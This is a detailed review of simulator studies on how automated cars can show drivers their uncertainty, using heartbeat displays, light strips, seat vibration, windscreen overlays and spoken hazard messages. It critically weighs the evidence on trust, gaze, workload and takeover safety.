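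Averaged over the three rated fog levels, trust was 61 per cent in the informed group and 76 per cent in the other. These averages alone would have been misleading, because the two groups' ratings agreed in the clearest conditions.

The uninformed drivers had also heard in their briefing that automated cars can fail. They still trusted the car as much at 396 m as at 1,006 m, so apparently neither the briefing nor the fog on the screen made them think this car was having difficulty. Some of the display's effect may come from the explanation the informed group received with it.

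These ratings distinguish between levels of capability, which Lee and See call resolution. It is less certain that they were well calibrated, since nobody established that 43 per cent was the right rating for a car in moderate fog. Participants might also have based their answers on the displayed heart rate without feeling any differently about the car. That would not easily explain why they completed fewer searches as the fog thickened.

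The researchers propose that the display adjusts trust, trust directs attention, and attention improves the takeover. Their figures suggest that rated trust accounts for only part of the second step. In their statistical model, each percentage point of trust went with 0.064 more searches a minute. Informed drivers' trust fell by 34 points between the clearest conditions and 396 m, so the model would predict about 2 fewer searches a minute, but they completed 7.5 fewer. The model may understate the role of trust because a single spoken rating is a noisy measure, but many drivers may simply have looked up when the heart rate rose.

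### A safer takeover that was hardly faster

| | Informed | Uninformed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover time** | 2.090 s | 2.356 s | not significant |
| **Minimum time to collision** | 2.765 s | 1.641 s | p = .032 |
| **Maximum lateral acceleration, journal article** | 1.635 m/s² | 2.450 m/s² | p = .010 |
| **Maximum lateral acceleration, thesis** | 2.021 m/s² | 2.278 m/s² | not significant |

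Informed drivers touched the controls only 0.27 s sooner on average, but their minimum time to collision was 1.12 s longer.

The group averages suggest that about three quarters of the gain in minimum time to collision came after drivers first touched the controls. The software wrongly recorded zero whenever a car passed the stopped vehicle in the next lane, so for drivers who changed lanes, Kunze used the time to collision when they began to move over. If a car was still doing 70 mph, the informed drivers' average of 2.765 s means that the lane change began about 4.2 s after the request, and the uninformed drivers' 1.641 s means about 5.4 s. Informed drivers would then have taken 2.1 s from their first input to the start of the lane change, and uninformed drivers 3.0 s. The estimate is less exact if any drivers braked.

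The fog probably also limited the benefit of taking over quickly. When the alarm sounded, the stopped vehicle was 219 m away and visibility was 91 m. If the simulated fog hid everything beyond that distance, a car still travelling at 70 mph would have continued for another 4.1 s before the obstacle came into view, 2.9 s before impact. A driver who took the wheel after one second would have seen only fog for the next three, unless they braked immediately. The informed group's average of 2.8 s is about what one would expect from people who were already watching the road and moved over as soon as the vehicle appeared.

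Informed drivers seem to have known more about the traffic around them. Midway through the drive, in a copy of the takeover scene without the stopped vehicle, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked four questions. Informed drivers answered 46 of 68 questions correctly and uninformed drivers 33 (p = .037). The test treats all 136 answers as independent, but they came from only 34 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Informed drivers did better at naming their own lane (13 correct against 8) and at saying whether other vehicles were around them (15 against 10). They were barely better at giving those vehicles' positions (9 against 7) or the relative speed of the nearest one (9 against 8), both of which a driver needs to know to decide when to change lanes.

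The informed group's lower lateral acceleration would indicate a gentler swerve, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when Kunze reanalysed the data for the thesis. He had removed outliers unrelated to the takeover, including a peak recorded 15 s after the request. Removing high values cannot raise an average, yet the informed group's average rose by almost a quarter, so he must have changed something else as well. It seems safest not to count smoother steering among the benefits.

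Helldin's informed drivers took control faster, but the informed drivers in this study did not clearly do so. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both groups from becoming drowsy and so made them equally quick. Chance is another possible explanation, because takeover times varied so much between drivers that the result is compatible with informed drivers being anywhere from 1.4 s faster to 0.9 s slower.

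### The cost of a display that must be watched

After the drive, participants rated six kinds of workload on seven-point scales. Informed drivers reported much more effort (5.53 against 3.71, p < .001), but the other five ratings, including mental demand and frustration, did not differ significantly. In interviews, informed drivers particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes. The animation does not seem to have alarmed them, since their own heart rates did not differ from the uninformed group's.

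Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 33 of the participants looked during the 80 s before the takeover request. The figures below are shares of the total time. They do not add up to 100 per cent because they count only steady fixations, not the eye movements between them.

| | Uninformed, good visibility | Uninformed, thick fog | Informed, good visibility | Informed, thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
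| **Road** | 10% | 11% | 14% | 34% |
| **Tablet** | 45% | 45% | 27% | 7% |
| **Uncertainty display** | – | – | 5% | 11% |

In thick fog, informed drivers watched the road for three times as long as uninformed drivers did and almost stopped looking at the tablet. But they also spent 4.8 of the last 40 s before the takeover request looking at the display. The researchers report this as 12 per cent of the time (11 in the thesis's table), and it is about a fifth of all the fixation time in the table. Drivers could have used those seconds to look for the stopped vehicle.

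Informed drivers also made fewer searches on the tablet when the heart rate was at its lowest, at 24.6 a minute against 28.7 (14 per cent fewer). Kunze and colleagues call this difference significant, but the test they report does not establish that. Their model is set up so that its estimate of the display's effect (15 fewer searches a minute, p < .001) applies at zero visibility. For the clearest conditions, the model gives a difference of about 4.5 searches a minute, but they report no test of that difference.

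If that smaller loss is real, it would probably matter more than the large one in fog. In an hour's drive with 3 minutes of the thickest fog and 57 minutes of good visibility, at the rates in the experiment, an informed driver would complete 39 fewer searches in the fog and 234 fewer in the rest of the hour. About 86 per cent of the loss would occur in good visibility, where drivers still have to look at the panel every few seconds to learn that nothing has changed.

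Drivers' extra effort could fade with experience, along with part of the safety gain. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study by Large and colleagues in which monitoring a visual uncertainty display for a long time led people to miss changes. The demands of monitoring the display led Kunze and colleagues to try signals that people can notice without looking at them.

### Why gaze moved the other way in the snow

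Helldin's informed drivers looked away from the road more than the control group did, while informed drivers in the fog study looked away less. The definitions differ slightly, because time spent looking at Helldin's seven bars counted as looking away. But that can't fully explain the opposite results, since informed drivers in the fog study spent more time looking at the road itself, even when visibility was good.

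The behaviour of the control groups is a more likely reason. Uninformed drivers in the fog experiment had an endless search task and looked at the road only about a tenth of the time, so a display could hardly have let them look away more. The bars in the snow could reduce drivers' glances at the road only if drivers without them glanced at it often. A display might therefore lead inattentive drivers to look at the road more and let attentive drivers check it somewhat less.

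The Loughborough gaze figures cover only 80 s shortly before the takeover, half of it in the thickest fog. The difference between the groups would shrink over a longer drive with mostly good visibility, but it would not reverse unless informed drivers eventually learned to treat a low heart rate on the display as a sign that they could ignore the road.

The heartbeat may also have been harder to read than the bars. At 50 beats a minute the beats are 1.2 s apart, so judging the rate from the rhythm takes more than a second. The number is quicker to read, but the driver has to remember that the scale runs from 50 to 140, whereas a row of seven bars shows the whole range. The red flash was meant to attract attention when the rate rose, but it lasted only half a second, so a driver busy with the tablet could miss it.

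A later study, *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), compared three ways of keeping drivers aware of the road while they worked on another task on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view. According to a summary that Seeing Machines published under the same title in 2026, the study concluded that an uncertainty display alone may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. Interrupting the other task made drivers alternate between it and the road, and the researchers thought combining interruptions with an uncertainty display was promising. Uncertainty displays therefore don't reliably make drivers look at the road more, and the Loughborough result may partly depend on the particular display and task.

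### How strong the evidence is

The changes in trust and attention are the best-supported results because the researchers measured trust and search performance repeatedly and found large differences. Their model assumed that fog affected everyone within a group equally, which makes the p-values too small, but a much cruder comparison gives the same answer. At 396 m, average trust differed by 36 points between the groups, with a standard error of roughly 7.

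The evidence for a safer takeover is weaker, because it comes from one event per person and 17 people per group. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, but the observed difference was 0.77. The gain in minimum time to collision could plausibly be between 0.1 and 2.1 s, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. The researchers also tested four driving measures, and in the thesis version only one differed significantly. If the display had no effect, the chance of at least one such result in four independent tests would be almost one in five. The finding would be fairly weak on its own, but it is more believable because Beller's drivers also had a longer time to collision when they were informed.

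Using a single takeover made the failure less expected, although practice had already shown everyone what a takeover request was like. It also limited the experiment to one kind of scene, in which the car failed exactly when the display showed its highest uncertainty. Everyone met the fog levels in the same order, so the effects of fog are hard to separate from the effects of time. The uninformed group's ratings and search performance stayed steady, which suggests that time alone changed little, but informed drivers may have grown more wary after seeing the displayed heart rate rise once or twice.

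Both groups could see the fog, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. It might understate the display's benefit, because drivers without the display still had some warning through the windscreen. But fog also makes driving harder for people, so a driver absorbed in a tablet could have taken the displayed heart rate as a sign of bad weather and prepared for poor visibility without thinking about the car's sensors. To tell whether drivers respond to the car's uncertainty or only to poor visibility, researchers would have to raise the displayed uncertainty on a road that looks easy to a human driver, such as one whose lane markings are clear enough for people but too worn for the car's camera.

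## Uncertainty displays that drivers need not watch

Drivers in the Loughborough fog experiment had to keep checking the heartbeat display for changes, and a driver absorbed in a film might not check often enough.

Kunze measured the resulting delay in a later simulator test with 24 people. When the displayed heart rate rose from its lowest level, drivers busy with the letter search took an average of 7.8 s to look at the road. By comparison, a takeover request in the same simulator came 7 s before the car would hit the obstacle. The delays varied widely (standard deviation 8.2 s), so some drivers must have looked up quickly while others kept searching much longer than average. A few may have noticed the change and decided it could wait.

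Some designers have tried to shorten this delay by putting the signal at the edge of the driver's vision or using touch and sound. Others have moved the display to where the driver is already looking.

### A light strip and a vibrating seat

People see little detail or colour at the edge of their vision, but they notice movement there. Kunze's alternative to the heartbeat combined a strip of lights on top of the centre console, just above the tablet, with vibration motors in the seat. The strip stayed dark when uncertainty was very low. As uncertainty rose, the strip lit up, grew wider and turned red, and at the highest level it pulsed. Pulses of light and a vibration that grew stronger marked changes to a higher level, so drivers did not need to watch the strip.

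Five interface experts had reviewed an earlier version of the display, which turned red at fairly low uncertainty. One objected that red should be kept for critical situations, and Kunze changed the display. The experts also found that nothing showed whether it was working. The strip is dark when the car is confident, so a broken strip would look the same, and Kunze added separate lights to show that it was on.

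The 24 participants (14 women, average age 27) each completed two 20-minute drives in a Level 3 car, one with the heartbeat display and one with the strip and seat. Half started with the heartbeat display. Fog again determined the level of uncertainty, and each drive included one takeover request with a stopped vehicle ahead.

| | Heartbeat on dashboard | Light strip and seat | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
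| **Minimum time to collision** | 2.50 s | 3.50 s | p = .020 |
| **Takeover time** | 1.99 s | 1.25 s | not significant |
| **Gaze on road, highest uncertainty** | 32% | 45% | p = .002 |
| **Gaze on uncertainty display, highest uncertainty** | 8% | 1% | p < .001 |
| **Mental demand** | 5.25 | 3.08 | p < .001 |
| **Effort** | 5.17 | 3.13 | p < .001 |

With the strip and seat, drivers looked at the road 2.6 s after uncertainty first rose, instead of 7.8 s. At 70 mph, the car travels about 163 m in those 5.2 s. The thesis reports these delays and the takeovers in separate chapters, but the participants and gaze figures are the same in both, so neither chapter independently confirms the other.

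The extra second of minimum time to collision is an estimate, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 s. The increase fits the gaze data, because drivers who barely looked at the display had more time to watch the road. Twenty of the 24 drivers preferred the strip and seat. One said they had looked at the numbers more often because they weren't confident of noticing a change.

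Trust ratings fell by 17 to 19 percentage points for each step up in uncertainty, with no significant difference between the two displays, so drivers apparently didn't need a number to adjust their trust. Every driver had a display, so this experiment alone can't rule out that the fog itself lowered the ratings, though moderate fog alone had not lowered trust in the earlier experiment.

The strip helped less with the non-driving task. At the lowest uncertainty, where a display that needs no checking should help most, drivers completed 30.9 searches a minute with the strip and 29.9 with the heartbeat, a difference that could be due to chance.

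Kunze changed several things at once. The strip was closer to the tablet than the heartbeat was, it showed no number, it pulsed, and it came with vibration. Any of these could have produced the benefit, and Kunze acknowledges that the dashboard display would probably have scored better with some of the same features. The strip's position may matter a great deal, because drivers were looking at a tablet directly below it. Someone reading a phone in their lap would see less of the strip but would still feel the seat vibrate. Bright sunlight could also wash out the light, which would not show up in a laboratory test.

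In the two Loughborough experiments, minimum time to collision was 1.1 s longer with the heartbeat than with no display, and 1.0 s longer with the strip than with the heartbeat. These gains can't reliably be added to give 2.1 s for the strip over no display, because they come from different people, and drivers in the second experiment met two takeovers instead of one. Neither experiment compared the strip directly with no display.

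The workload ratings should be read with the same caution because, as Kunze points out, people who have tried two displays may use the scale differently from people who have tried one. Drivers rated their effort at 3.13 with the strip, slightly below the 3.71 that uninformed drivers reported in the first experiment. This suggests that the strip removes most of the extra effort of being informed.

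### Drawing uncertainty on the road

An augmented-reality display projects graphics onto the windscreen so that they appear to lie on the road, and a driver can read them without looking away from the traffic. Ordinary head-up displays don't guarantee this, because drivers may focus on the projected text instead of the road behind it.

Kunze and colleagues designed an overlay with a large shape along the lane for steering and bars ahead of the car for braking and accelerating. To find the best way to vary these graphics, they showed 46 people pictures on a desktop monitor. For each of 11 visual features, such as colour, size and flashing rate, participants ranked three pictures by urgency and rated how well the feature suited the purpose.

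The agreement score is 1 if everybody chooses the same order and 0.5 if there is no agreement on the direction. Colour hue, running from blue through purple to red, scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. It also received the highest preference ratings, 83 and 79 out of 100, while no other feature reached 70. Changing the width of the lane overlay scored only 0.57, so drivers could easily read it the wrong way round.

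Some conventions from map-making also failed. Cartographers may use weaker colours for areas where their data are uncertain, but participants judged stronger colours more urgent. An overlay that faded as the car's uncertainty increased would probably make drivers less watchful when they needed to pay more attention.

These results concern legibility, since nobody drove or took over. Participants also saw the three levels side by side, which makes them easier to tell apart than they would be on the road. The larger limitation is that an overlay on the windscreen doesn't help someone looking down at a tablet. It is better suited to a Level 2 driver who is already watching the road than to a Level 3 driver who is not.

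Showing uncertainty separately for steering and speed may not be worthwhile either. Kunze tested this with 20 people, using dashboard symbols that changed from blue to red and shook when the car became uncertain. One drive used a single symbol for the whole car, and the other used one symbol for steering and one for speed. The automation then failed silently, 4 s from a collision with a vehicle ahead, either in a curve or on a straight road.

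Showing two symbols instead of one made no significant difference to takeovers. In the curve, the average minimum time to collision was 1.4 s with two symbols and 1.2 s with one, and on the straight it was 2.3 s with both displays. Ten people preferred two symbols, eight preferred one and two were undecided. Kunze had wondered whether drivers with separate symbols would take over only the function marked as uncertain, but with each display 14 of the 20 takeovers involved both steering and a pedal. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about distracted drivers because participants had no other task and were told to monitor the car.

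### Sounds and jerks at the steering wheel

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, combined visual, auditory and tactile signals in a simulated Level 2 car. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a full-cab simulator in France in three weekly sessions. One group had basic instruments that showed which functions were on. The other group also had a cloud symbol on the instrument panel that turned yellow when the automation was approaching a limit, and large and red when it was about to reach one. A message with the cloud gave the reason and an instruction, such as to slow down for a sharp bend.

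The sounds and the steering wheel mostly signalled the handover itself. Drivers heard two falling notes when they had to steer, and three when they also had to control speed. The wheel was stiffer while the automation was steering, and it jerked when the automation stopped. The notes and jerks were on-off signals, whereas the cloud had two levels of warning.

The researchers wanted to improve mode awareness, which means knowing which functions are active and how they behave. They looked for it in answers to a questionnaire, in gaze, and in how well people drove after the automation stopped. The display had significant effects in some situations only:

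| Effect of the multimodal display | Sharp bends | Traffic jams | Fog | Erased lane markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More gaze on the instruments beforehand** | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Better knowledge of the limits** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Better control of the car afterwards** | no | no | yes | no |

Drivers did not get all three benefits in any one situation. In bends, they knew more about the automation but steered no better when it stopped. Their steering did improve in fog, although they knew no more about the automation there.

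The gain in knowledge may have depended partly on how long the message was visible. It appeared for 20 s before bends and 8 s before traffic jams, but for only 3 s before fog and erased markings, which Monsaingeon and colleagues think was too short to read it. The gain is also uncertain, because only two of the 12 knowledge questions showed a significant effect of the display. If the questions were independent, two or more would do so by chance about 12 per cent of the time. On the traffic-jam question, the better-informed group averaged only 3.8 out of 10, against 2.0 for the others.

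In fog, drivers with the multimodal display stayed about 0.3 m from the centre of the lane, and the others about 0.43 m. (The article's text swaps these averages, but its table and interpretation match the order given here.) The researchers suggest that the display helped because drivers saw the cloud in their peripheral vision. The notes and the jerk are at least as likely an explanation, since both came just as the driver had to start steering.

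Trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale between the first and last drives with the multimodal display, compared with a median change of zero with the basic one (p = .017). Participants rated their trust for each drive as a whole, so the rise doesn't show that trust became better calibrated. All participants had been selected for a positive attitude to automation.

Workload was higher with the multimodal display, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2 in the other group. It fell with practice in both groups, but the gap between them did not narrow significantly. A display that uses more senses isn't necessarily easier to use if it also gives drivers more text to read.

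### Interrupting the film

A driver watching a film on the windscreen at least has the display and the road in the same direction. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving*, simulated this with 215 people at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. Participants sat in a real car body while a recorded 14-minute drive through a city played around them and short documentaries ran on a simulated head-up display.

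One group saw only the documentaries. For a second group, bars on either side of the picture grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when uncertainty passed a threshold, but the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. Eighteen specialists had rated the difficulty of the drive moment by moment, and the researchers used the average of their ratings as the car's uncertainty.

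| Average time looking at the film area | Film only | Bars | Interruptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole drive** | 473 s | 512 s | 376 s | 355 s |
| **Low to medium uncertainty** | 430 s | 465 s | 352 s | 332 s |

The second row is more informative because it leaves out the periods when the picture was missing. People who had experienced interruptions looked at the film less even while it was playing. Viewing increased slightly with the bars alone, but this could easily be chance (p = .63).

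The gaze maps showed where each group was looking at every moment. After an interruption, people kept glancing at the road in a shared rhythm, which Gerber and colleagues call an echo. The group with bars alone looked at a smaller area and was late to look at a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road. People with both bars and interruptions turned to the road earliest, perhaps because the bars let them see an interruption coming.

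The evidence for an advantage from combining the two comes mainly from these maps. The first author identified the patterns by watching the gaze video repeatedly. The total viewing times of the two interruption groups did not differ significantly (p = .90). The benefit of interruptions over bars is better supported, because it also appears in the viewing times.

Looking at the road more did not clearly help participants notice more. They had to press a button whenever they saw a special sign beside the road, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they caught or how quickly they responded. The film was also partly transparent, so some people who seemed to be watching it may have been looking through it. Usability ratings were almost identical in all four groups, which suggests that people will put up with interruptions, at least over a quarter of an hour and during a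 film they didn't choose.

### The displays compared

Each effect below is relative to the comparison in the second column.

| Display | Compared with | Sense | Graded or on-off | Gaze | Takeover | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light strip and seat** | Heartbeat display | Sight, touch | Graded | More on road | More room | No clear difference | Lower |
| **Separate steering and speed symbols** | One symbol | Sight | On-off | Not reported | No clear difference | Not measured | Not rated |
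| **Overlay on the road** | Other ways of drawing it | Sight | Graded | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| **Cloud, notes and wheel** | Basic instruments | Sight, hearing, touch | Both | More on instruments in two situations | Better steering in fog only | Rose more | Higher |
| **Bars beside film** | Film only | Sight | Graded | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
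| **Interrupted film** | Film only | Sight | On-off | Less on film | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| **Bars and interruptions** | Film only | Sight | Both | Less on film | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The strip lowered workload and the cloud raised it, but the two were compared with different displays. The strip was compared with the heartbeat, which drivers already found tiring, and the cloud with a display that had almost nothing to read. The cloud might also lower workload if it were compared with the heartbeat.

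The researchers also disagree about where drivers should look. Monsaingeon and colleagues counted more gaze on the instruments before a handover as a success because it showed that drivers were following the state of the automation, whereas Kunze wanted less gaze on the display so that drivers could watch the road more. A driver has time for both when a bend is 20 s away, but if the lane markings run out in 3 s, reading a dashboard message takes time away from watching the road.

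## Saying the car is unsure, or saying what is ahead

The heartbeat, the light strip and most of the other displays described so far showed drivers how unsure the car was, but not why. A car could instead tell its driver what is making the drive difficult. Drivers seem to prefer this, but the evidence that it makes takeovers safer is weaker than it first appears.

### Two messages about one stopped car

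Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 70 mph while its driver reads on a tablet. A broken-down vehicle is stopped in its lane 219 m ahead, or 7 s away. The automation can brake, but it can't steer around an obstacle.

In one version of the car, the driver hears "I may not manage this." She learns from this that the car is unsure and that she may have to step in, but not what the trouble is. She has to look for the cause, which could be the lane markings, a lorry merging from the right or a fault in the car.

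In another version she hears "Stopped vehicle ahead," a statement about conditions. She knows where to look, and it is fairly obvious that she should brake or change lanes. But she still doesn't know whether the car will deal with the vehicle by itself. If she believes it can steer around obstacles, she may go back to her tablet.

In an invented example, she needs 1 s to look up, 2 s to find an unnamed hazard or 0.5 s to find a named one, and 1 s to decide what to do. If the message comes 7 s before impact, she acts 3 s before impact when the car says it is unsure, and 4.5 s before when it describes the conditions ahead. If the message came 20 s before impact, she would have at least 16 s left either way, and the 1.5 s difference would hardly matter.

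The two messages also require different information. The car can warn of a stopped vehicle only if it has detected one. In fog, its sensors may return too little to identify anything, so it would have good reason to say it is unsure but no specific hazard to name. "Fog ahead" would be a compromise, since it names the condition but not what the fog might hide.

Drivers can also judge the car by either message. A driver who hears about a stopped vehicle before seeing it learns that the sensors work, whereas "I may not manage this" reminds her that the automation has limits. The two messages could therefore affect her trust differently even if they helped her equally.

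Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues compared the two kinds of information in a 2016 user study, *Towards trustworthy automation*, calling them internal and external awareness. Expressing the system's own uncertainty harmed drivers' experience and performance, while conveying external conditions helped. This finding is the closest to the question, but it conflicts with the safety results for Beller's uncertain face and the heartbeat display. An uncertainty display can fail because it is hard to read or comes too late, so a poor result for one doesn't show that all of them are ineffective.

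### "Stopped vehicle ahead"

At the University of Michigan, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) tested statements about driving conditions in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. They analysed data from 30 drivers (22 men, average age 26) in a static simulator with three screens. Each participant drove on a two-lane highway at 70 mph for about 10 minutes in each of three experimental conditions, in a balanced order.

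Four stopped vehicles appeared in every session, two or three of them in the driver's own lane. Before the drive, participants learned that the car could not steer around these, so they would have to take over. During the drive, they searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for each Q, lost 15 for coming within 76 m of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and lost 25 for a collision or last-moment automatic braking. The highest scorers won cash.

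In one condition drivers heard nothing. In another they heard "Stopped vehicle ahead" 5 s before reaching the vehicle. In the third they heard the same words 6.5 s before reaching it, then at 5 s either "Take control now" or "No action needed", depending on the lane.

| | No message | Hazard named | Hazard named, then instruction | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust score** | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | p = .02 |
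| **Understanding of the situation (1–7)** | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 | p = .03 |
| **Time spent looking at the road** | 18% | 12% | 12.5% | p = .025 |
| **Takeover, after the vehicle appeared** | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s | p = .04 |
| **Distance left at the lane change** | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m | p = .048 |

Naming the hazard raised trust, and adding the instruction did not raise it significantly further. Drivers also looked at the road about a third less with either message. Their overall scores for situation awareness rose from 7.9 to 8.2 and 8.9, but these totals seem to omit a subtraction in the researchers' formula. With the subtraction, the scores are about 5.1, 5.9 and 6.7, provided that one printed value (2.2, where the totals imply 4.2) is a misprint.

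The takeover results are less encouraging. When drivers heard the instruction, they left 45 m less room (1.4 s at 70 mph) than when they heard only the hazard. Petersen and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign of trust, and it probably was, but it left little safety margin because the average lane change came only 9 m before drivers would have lost points.

The hazard message probably did not cause the earlier takeovers in the middle column. Each vehicle appeared about 14 s before the car would reach it, and drivers heard "Stopped vehicle ahead" 9 s after it appeared. By then, the average driver had already taken control. With the instruction, drivers took control on average about a second after "Take control now", as if they had waited for it.

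The University of Michigan news item *Building trust between driverless car and driver* reported that more information led to both higher trust and better performance on the other task. The claim about performance needs qualifying, because in a model that included trust, the type of message made almost no difference to the number of letters drivers found (about 0.3 for each step up in information, on a base of 145; p = .81). The benefit appeared only in combination with trust. Among drivers who received the instruction, those who trusted the car more found more letters, whereas trust made little difference in the other two conditions.

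This makes sense if the useful part was "No action needed". A driver who hears only that a vehicle has stopped must look up to see which lane it is in, however much she trusts the car. Telling her that no action is needed lets her keep searching for letters. But the researchers measured trust after each drive and did not control it, so finding plenty of letters might have made a driver trust the car more.

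None of the messages expressed doubt, so the experiment can't show that naming a hazard is better than admitting uncertainty. Participants also knew in advance that the car could not get past a stopped vehicle, so to them "Stopped vehicle ahead" also meant, roughly, that the car couldn't manage if the vehicle was in its lane. Drivers who didn't know the car's limits would have learned less from the same message.

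### Explanations that are sometimes wrong

Telling a driver the cause of a warning helps only if the cause is correct. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) varied both the accuracy of spoken explanations and the way drivers received them. Thirty people (12 women, average age 25) drove a simulated Level 3 car that spoke through a small humanoid robot. The robot gave half of them only true information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the others was false.

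Each of the 30 drivers drove twice. On the first drive, the robot told them what was happening and why. On the second, it told them only what was happening, and they could say "more information" up to twice per event. Nine drivers never asked for more information.

Drivers with the accurate robot took control 1.54 s after the takeover request, and those with the inaccurate robot took control after 2.45 s (p = .037). Whether drivers received the reason automatically or when they asked for it made no significant difference (p = .91). Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had noticed the robot make an error checked the road before acting. This is plausible, but the researchers did not record where drivers were looking.

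Drivers could ignore a takeover request, and the car would then avoid the obstacle by itself. The two groups complied about equally on the first drive, but on the second, drivers with the inaccurate robot complied less often than those with the accurate one (p = .035). The researchers conclude that full explanations hid the robot's unreliability and led to too much trust.

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. Drivers ignored only 9 of 240 requests in the whole experiment. The drive with full explanations always came first, so the inaccurate group might have complied less in the second drive simply because they had heard more false statements by then. Trust questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the inaccurate and accurate groups, or between the two drives.

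Eighteen people preferred to hear the reason at once, and the other 12 preferred the shorter messages. Drivers reported slightly more effort with the shorter messages (p = .05), and several comments mentioned anxiety at not knowing enough. The robot never said it was unsure, so the experiment did not directly test admissions of uncertainty. It does show that specific messages carry a risk, because a driver who hears the wrong reason may look for the wrong thing. A general warning such as "I may not manage this" avoids that risk.

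### Adding a risk to the explanation

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, added information in layers. They showed 340 American drivers, recruited online, six short videos in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian emerged from behind a bus.

One group saw no explanation. In the pedestrian scenario, a second group saw "Running pedestrian detected", a third was also told that the pedestrian intended to cross, and a fourth saw both statements plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian". About half the people who got explanations also heard them spoken.

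Trust was highest in the third group, and significantly higher than with no explanation (p = .011), with detection alone (p = .036) or with the added risk (p = .047). These differences were small, since the level of explanation accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in trust. The third group also reported more mental workload than the first two.

The last layer in the researchers' scheme stated the risk, describing what would happen if the car did not act as it did. This resembles an admission of doubt but is not one. A viewer could easily have taken it to mean that the car expected to hit somebody. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest instead that the risk was redundant once people knew the pedestrian meant to cross. The amount of text may have mattered too, because people were more satisfied with the longest explanation when they could also hear it.

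The participants in this study did not drive and could not intervene, but explanations still changed how much they trusted the car. An explanation can therefore raise trust even when people cannot act on it.

### Can a driver act on doubt?

One explanation for these results is that drivers can act on a warning that names the hazard, but not on one that only signals the car's uncertainty. This is intuitive and fits the result of Rezvani and colleagues. If it is right, naming the hazard should improve driving, and signalling uncertainty alone should have little or no effect.

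An older Stanford experiment only partly supports the first prediction. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically in emergencies. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking", a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", a quarter heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a quarter heard nothing.

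Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard why. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence, so naming the hazard helped only when drivers also heard what the car was doing. Drivers accepted the car more readily when they heard about the obstacle, so here too their approval did not match how well they drove.

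The comparison is loose, because "Car is braking" doesn't express uncertainty and these students were driving the car themselves. Of the six driving measures, only road-edge excursions showed an effect. Drivers who heard the full message felt worst about it, though the published p-value (below .001) doesn't match the test statistic, which gives about .02.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared showing drivers what the car had detected with showing them what it planned to do. The study put 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. One group saw boxes around everything the car had detected, another saw its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the box around the hazard was missing, the path ran straight into the hazard, or both.

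The boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their situation awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale that went up to 7. The path raised trust by 15.5 points, and the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8; the average trust rating was 45.7. Participants gave these ratings after each event, so the displays raised trust in a car that had just failed to react to a hazard, which is hard to describe as better calibration.

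No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Situation awareness did predict success, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the displays help by improving it. With 12 drivers per display, they could easily have missed a moderate direct effect. They left out the car's numerical confidence to avoid overloading drivers, so the effect of telling drivers how uncertain the car is again went untested. Still, a driver who sees a pedestrian without a box can work out that the car has missed her, which the car could not have reported because it had not detected her.

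The prediction about signals that express uncertainty without giving a reason is less well supported, because Beller's uncertain face and the heartbeat display were both signals of this kind and both helped. Drivers could respond usefully to either one by looking at the road. In the fog, they could see the reason for the uncertainty as soon as they looked up, and they had 40 s to do so before the takeover request.

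Warning drivers only that the car is uncertain therefore seems to help when they have time to look for the cause and can see it. It should help much less when only a few seconds remain, or when nothing outside looks wrong. This after-the-fact explanation would reconcile most of the results, but no experiment described here varied both the message and the time available.

Another difference, unrelated to hazards, is that graded displays report good conditions as well as bad ones, while a spoken "I may not manage this" is given only in bad conditions. The spoken warning may therefore lower trust more.

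### An experiment that could decide it

Koo's design would suit this question with different messages. Each driver would hear one of four before a possible takeover: "I may not manage this", "Stopped vehicle ahead", both, or a neutral announcement such as the time of day. The neutral announcement serves as a control because any voice may make a driver look up.

Half the messages should come 5 s before the hazard and half 20 s before, with the stopped vehicle in plain view. In half the scenes the car should turn out to cope by itself. Otherwise a driver who grabbed the wheel at every message would look safe, although she had given up on automation that worked. The rival explanations would then predict different results:

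| Explanation | Self-doubt compared with the neutral announcement | Named hazard compared with self-doubt |
|---|---|---|
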